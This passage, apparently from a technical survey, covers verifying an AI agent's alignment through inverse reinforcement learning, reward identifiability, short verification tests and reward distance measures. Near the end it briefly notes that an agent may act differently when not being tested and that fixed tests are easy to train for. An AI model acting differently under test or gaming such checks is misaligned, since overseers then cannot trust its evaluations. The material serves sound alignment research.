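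The options available to the agent also matter. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can reach only three kinds of box, while Bob can reach five, including the two best. Delegating raises her average payoff from 0.67 to 1.90 (own calculation), so she could pay Bob any fee less than 1.23 and still benefit. An agent with wider reach could also encounter much worse options. Comparing choices only on menus that both parties can face would reveal neither the potential gain nor this risk.

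Delegating every possible decision requires far more. Herrmann and colleagues report that if the agent shares the principal's values, she should delegate everything only if she totally trusts its beliefs, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she expects at least that amount too. They prove that if its values may differ from hers, she should delegate everything only if learning its beliefs and values would give her the same strict preferences between actions as the agent has. The result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, knows its own beliefs and values, and could face a rich enough range of actions.

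A narrower task can require much less. Suppose the principal gives rain a 50% chance, and the agent will say either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is so underconfident that rain is certain when it says 60% and impossible when it says 40%. If she knew its forecast, she would disagree with it at some prices about whether to take a bet on rain. But for bets on rain alone, she always expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing without its forecast.

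The proof of the general theorem also suggests a way to learn an agent's beliefs without asking for them. An analyst could let the agent choose between two bets that pay the same prize on different events. If the agent cares only about the prize, its choice shows which event it thinks more likely, however much it values the prize. Having it choose between a bet on illness and a lottery with a known chance of winning would give a number for its belief (own inference). The analyst could compare that number with the probability the agent reports, and use it to estimate the costs. This method still assumes that the agent chooses what it expects to be better for it, so a reversed planner would give a reversed answer.

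## Testing alignment with chosen questions

A principal can sometimes check that an agent will choose well for her without learning the agent's preferences. Suppose her agent must pick one of three travel plans, which differ in how much quiet they offer and how close they keep her to her meetings. She cares about both equally, so a plan's value to her is its total quiet plus its total closeness.

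| Plan | Quiet | Closeness | Worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

An agent with positive weights $w_1$ on quiet and $w_2$ on closeness prefers the park plan to the suburb plan when $0.6w_1+0.6w_2>w_1$, or equivalently when $w_1/w_2$ is below 3/2. It prefers the park plan to the centre plan when $w_1/w_2$ is above 2/3. If the analyst asks the agent to make both comparisons and it picks the park plan each time, it will also pick that plan from all three. (An agent with a zero or negative weight can't prefer the park plan in both comparisons.) The analyst still doesn't know the agent's weights, since any ratio between 2/3 and 3/2 gives the same answers.

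Shortcuts like this are most useful when a task takes several steps, because preferences are then even harder to recover from behaviour.

### Rewards in sequential decisions

In a sequential decision problem, the agent's action in one *state* (a situation it can be in) affects which state it faces next. A *reward function* gives a number for each action in each state, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1.

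In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the degeneracy mentioned earlier when they characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Noisy choices rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, since an agent with no preferences would pick every action equally often. But they still don't distinguish what the agent wants now from what it wants later.

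In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from sequential behaviour. Both fields use models in which an action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, measured in units of choice noise. This is the Luce rule with utility $e^Q$.

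Suppose a hotel chain gives anyone who stays on Monday a better room on Tuesday. Two agents have these rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9 (own example):

| | Patient agent | Loyal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chain hotel on Monday | 0 | 1.7 |
| Independent hotel on Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Better room on Tuesday | 3 | 0 |
| Standard room on Tuesday | 0 | 0 |

The patient agent dislikes the chain's Monday hotel but accepts it for the better room, so it values the chain at $0.9\times3=2.7$ and the independent hotel at 1. The loyal agent simply likes the chain. Both agents value the chain 1.7 more than the independent hotel, so both book it 85% of the time.

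Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how far this ambiguity extends. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any numbers $v(s)$, one for each state. In the same units, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The number $v(s)$ turns out to be the value to the agent of being in state $s$, and its behaviour doesn't reveal it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free. When there is only one state, the one free number is the arbitrary scale of the Luce utilities (own inference).

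Later work has not removed this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no estimation method can overcome it, because both rewards generate the same data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions, and adds that rewards in situations that never arise are also undetermined. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how a normalisation selects one of the rewards that fit the data. This choice simplifies calculation, but it is a convention and gives no evidence about whether an agent is patient or loyal.

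### Watching in several environments

If the chain ends its offer, the patient agent books the chain only 27% of the time, while the loyal agent books it as often as before. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior driven by the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, identifies that reward up to a constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for checking whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Each environment has its own version of the formula above, and both versions must produce the same reward. This gives a system of linear equations in $2n$ unknown values, which must have rank $2n-1$ so that only a constant remains free. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing either the discount factor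 or how often the agent's moves went astray was enough to satisfy the condition.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if some variable, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent might get a bonus in its reward whenever the sun shines, but since it can't affect the sun, the bonus never changes what it does (own illustration). For the same reason, the analyst may not need to know about the bonus. If observing the agent in a new environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the old observations already gives an optimal policy in the new environment. In a grid with random wind, observing experts under four different wind patterns did not identify the reward, but it was enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern.

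All these results assume that the analyst knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops that assumption. In a toy problem with two experts, it found a reward that reproduced both policies for every pair of discount factors, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately preserves the agents' strategic behaviour, instead of recovering the exact reward. Verifying alignment relaxes the task further, because the analyst doesn't have to estimate a reward at all.

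### A driving test for agents

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, want a short test, like a driving test, that a person can give to any agent. They define alignment by results. If $R$ is the principal's reward function, an agent with policy $\pi'$ is *$\epsilon$-aligned* when

$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest expected total reward that anyone could get for the human from state $s$, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected total reward that the agent gets for the human from that state. Alignment is exact when $\epsilon=0$.

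This definition differs from alignment in the Luce Alignment Model because it doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. A fully compliant agent counts as aligned whatever its preferences are. If the harbour hotel is always better for the principal but she books the station hotel a quarter of the time, an agent that copies this habit has her Luce utilities but isn't exactly aligned (own inference).

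Brown and colleagues call values *explicit* if their owner can write them down as a reward function, and *implicit* if she can only reveal them by acting or by comparing options. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of $k$ features, and that the agent shares those features and maximises its own reward. How many questions the analyst needs then depends on what the agent can answer:

| What the analyst asks for | Questions needed for exact alignment |
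|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | at most $k$ |
| The value it expects from chosen states and actions | at most $k(d+1)$, if an action can lead to at most $d$ states |
| Its preference between two courses of action | grows logarithmically with the precision required, for random pairs |

The argument behind the table generalises the comparisons between travel plans. On a graph of all possible weights, each comparison draws a line through the origin and keeps one side. The two comparisons leave the wedge where $w_1/w_2$ is between 2/3 and 3/2. In a sequential task, there is one such cut for each state and each pair of actions $a$ and $b$ where $a$ is best for the principal and $b$ isn't:

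$$w'\cdot(\Phi_a-\Phi_b)>0$$

The vector $w'$ contains the agent's weights, and $\Phi_a$ contains the discounted feature totals from taking $a$ and then following the principal's best policy. If every inequality holds, the agent can't gain under its own weights by replacing any single action in the principal's best policy with one that is worse for her. A standard theorem then implies that her policy is also optimal for the agent, and that any policy optimal for the agent is optimal for her. A few of the inequalities usually imply most of the others, which the analyst can discard.

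The inequalities have to be strict. Ng and Russell's set of rewards consistent with a policy allows ties, so it includes an agent whose weights are all zero and who might do anything. An agent with weights of 3 and 2 is indifferent between the suburb and park plans, so it could pick either.

The test can also be too strict. Suppose the principal likes plans A and B equally and plan C less, while the agent ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent serves her perfectly when all three plans are available, because it chooses A, but it fails a comparison between B and C (own example).

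### A test of constant length

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions are enough to verify $\epsilon$-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same reward for the principal. The analyst rescales the principal's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, then builds two environments. In each of the other states, both environments make the agent choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state.

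Suppose being at the garden hotel scores 0.6 for the principal. In one environment, the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best state, and the agent should stay. In the other, the chance is 65%, and the agent should gamble. If it makes both choices, the agent's score for the garden hotel lies between 0.55 and 0.65. If the agent passes this test for every state, the principal's loss is at most a tenth of the gap between the best and worst possible totals (own calculation).

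Calling this two questions understates the length of the test, because each question asks for a complete policy. With 100 states, the agent has to make 196 choices. An agent that passes has revealed its rewards to within 0.05 in every state, so a test for all future tasks comes close to identifying its preferences. The analyst does avoid having to search for an unknown reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how to do that search by designing environments, but the number of policies required grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Verification only checks whether the agent's rewards are close to the principal's, so if the agent fails, the analyst still doesn't know the agent's preferences.

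If the analyst can only watch a black-box agent act, and can't assume it is rational, no finite number of observations proves exact alignment. For example, an agent that acts badly in 1% of its visits to some state has a 37% chance of acting well in all of a hundred visits (own calculation).

### Experiments on grids and roads

In one of Brown and colleagues' test grids, an agent earns 50 points for crossing an island to reach a goal, but loses 1 point for every square of land it crosses and 50 for every square of water. Two comparisons of routes are enough to verify whether any rational agent is aligned with these preferences. One tests whether the agent prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and the other tests whether it prefers walking on land to entering water.

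Another experiment tested whether questions could catch 50 misaligned agents in each of a range of random grids. Tests that asked for the agent's reward weights or for comparisons between routes never passed a misaligned agent, but tests that asked what the agent would do in selected states sometimes did. One of the latter tests picks the states where the principal's best action is much better than the average action. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function stayed just as simple, because many of the questions tested the same thing.

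In an experiment with a driving simulator, the researchers assumed that the principal couldn't write down her values. A program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of trajectories, then built a test from her answers. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these used only six of her 100 answers. Accuracy improved little beyond 50 answers. The researchers counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much larger set of the same kind of question, drawn from over a thousand. The experiment therefore shows that results on a short test can predict results on a longer one, but not that they can predict how an agent drives.

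A pilot study based on the researchers' own preferences reached at most 72% accuracy on a set of agents chosen so that about half were aligned. The researchers labelled each agent as aligned or not by watching one of its trajectories and judging whether it looked reasonable. They admit that this method misses bad behaviour in situations a reasonable driver rarely gets into.

### Distances between reward functions

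A failed test doesn't show how far the agent is from passing. If the analyst has both the principal's and the agent's reward functions, for instance because the developer trained the agent on a known one, a distance between them measures how misaligned the agent is. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Multiplying a reward function by ten produces a large difference without changing which policies it favours. The difference between a tiny reward function and its negative is small, even though they favour opposite policies.

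*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that is zero for rewards that are equivalent in this sense and can be computed without training an agent. The paper proves that a small EPIC distance limits how much an optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other. *STARC* (2023) defines the worst-case loss more broadly and shows that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. The distances introduced in *STARC* give both bounds, but they depend on how actions lead from state to state, which EPIC leaves out by design. An analyst who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore still prefer EPIC.

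A STARC distance first removes the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, including shifts between present and future reward, then rescales both rewards and halves the gap between them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order when the distance is near 0, and in nearly the opposite order when it is near 1. It also notes that almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.5 indicates unrelated preferences rather than half-aligned ones.

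An agent can pass the test and still be a large distance from the principal. For a single choice, the calculation reduces to the normalised distance of Sourbut and colleagues. An agent with weights of 1.4 on quiet and 1 on closeness passes both comparisons of travel plans, but its distance from the principal is 0.46 (own calculation). It values the suburb plan well above the centre plan, whereas she is indifferent between them. This difference doesn't matter while the park plan is available. But if they had to choose between the suburb plan and a coin toss between the park and centre plans, the agent would choose the suburb plan and she would choose the coin toss.

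### What a pass depends on

The two comparisons guarantee the agent's choice only among the three plans. Suppose a fourth plan scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.2 for closeness. The principal values it at 1.1, so she still prefers the park plan, but the agent with weights of 1.4 and 1 now chooses the fourth plan (1.46 against 1.44). An agent that also cares about commission could pass too, if all three plans paid the same commission (own examples). The constant-length test covers new actions and environments, but not states or features that the analyst left out.

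The test depends even more on the agent's rationality. Suppose an agent has exactly the principal's weights but chooses by the Luce rule, with utility $e^{\text{worth}}$. It prefers the park plan to each alternative by only 0.2, so it picks that plan 55% of the time in each comparison and passes both only 30% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that tosses a coin (own calculation). The analyst would have to repeat the questions many times and compare frequencies, which gives up much of the saving in questions.

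An agent's answers may also be a poor predictor of how it acts. In Gupta's experiments, GPT-5.4 Mini named the priorities correctly but often chose badly, so it would have passed a test that asked only about priorities. An agent may behave differently when it is not being tested, and a short, fixed test is easy to train for (own inference).

Unlike the laboratory method, such a test doesn't estimate compliance. Suppose an agent defers to the principal's weights 90% of the time and otherwise uses its own weights of 3 and 1. It fails the test 10% of the time, by picking the suburb plan. The analyst could measure that error rate by repeating the comparison between the suburb and park plans, but an agent that defers 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin would have the same one (own calculation). An agent that always defers passes every time, whatever its own weights are, so the principal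 would have to test it again if an update made it less compliant.
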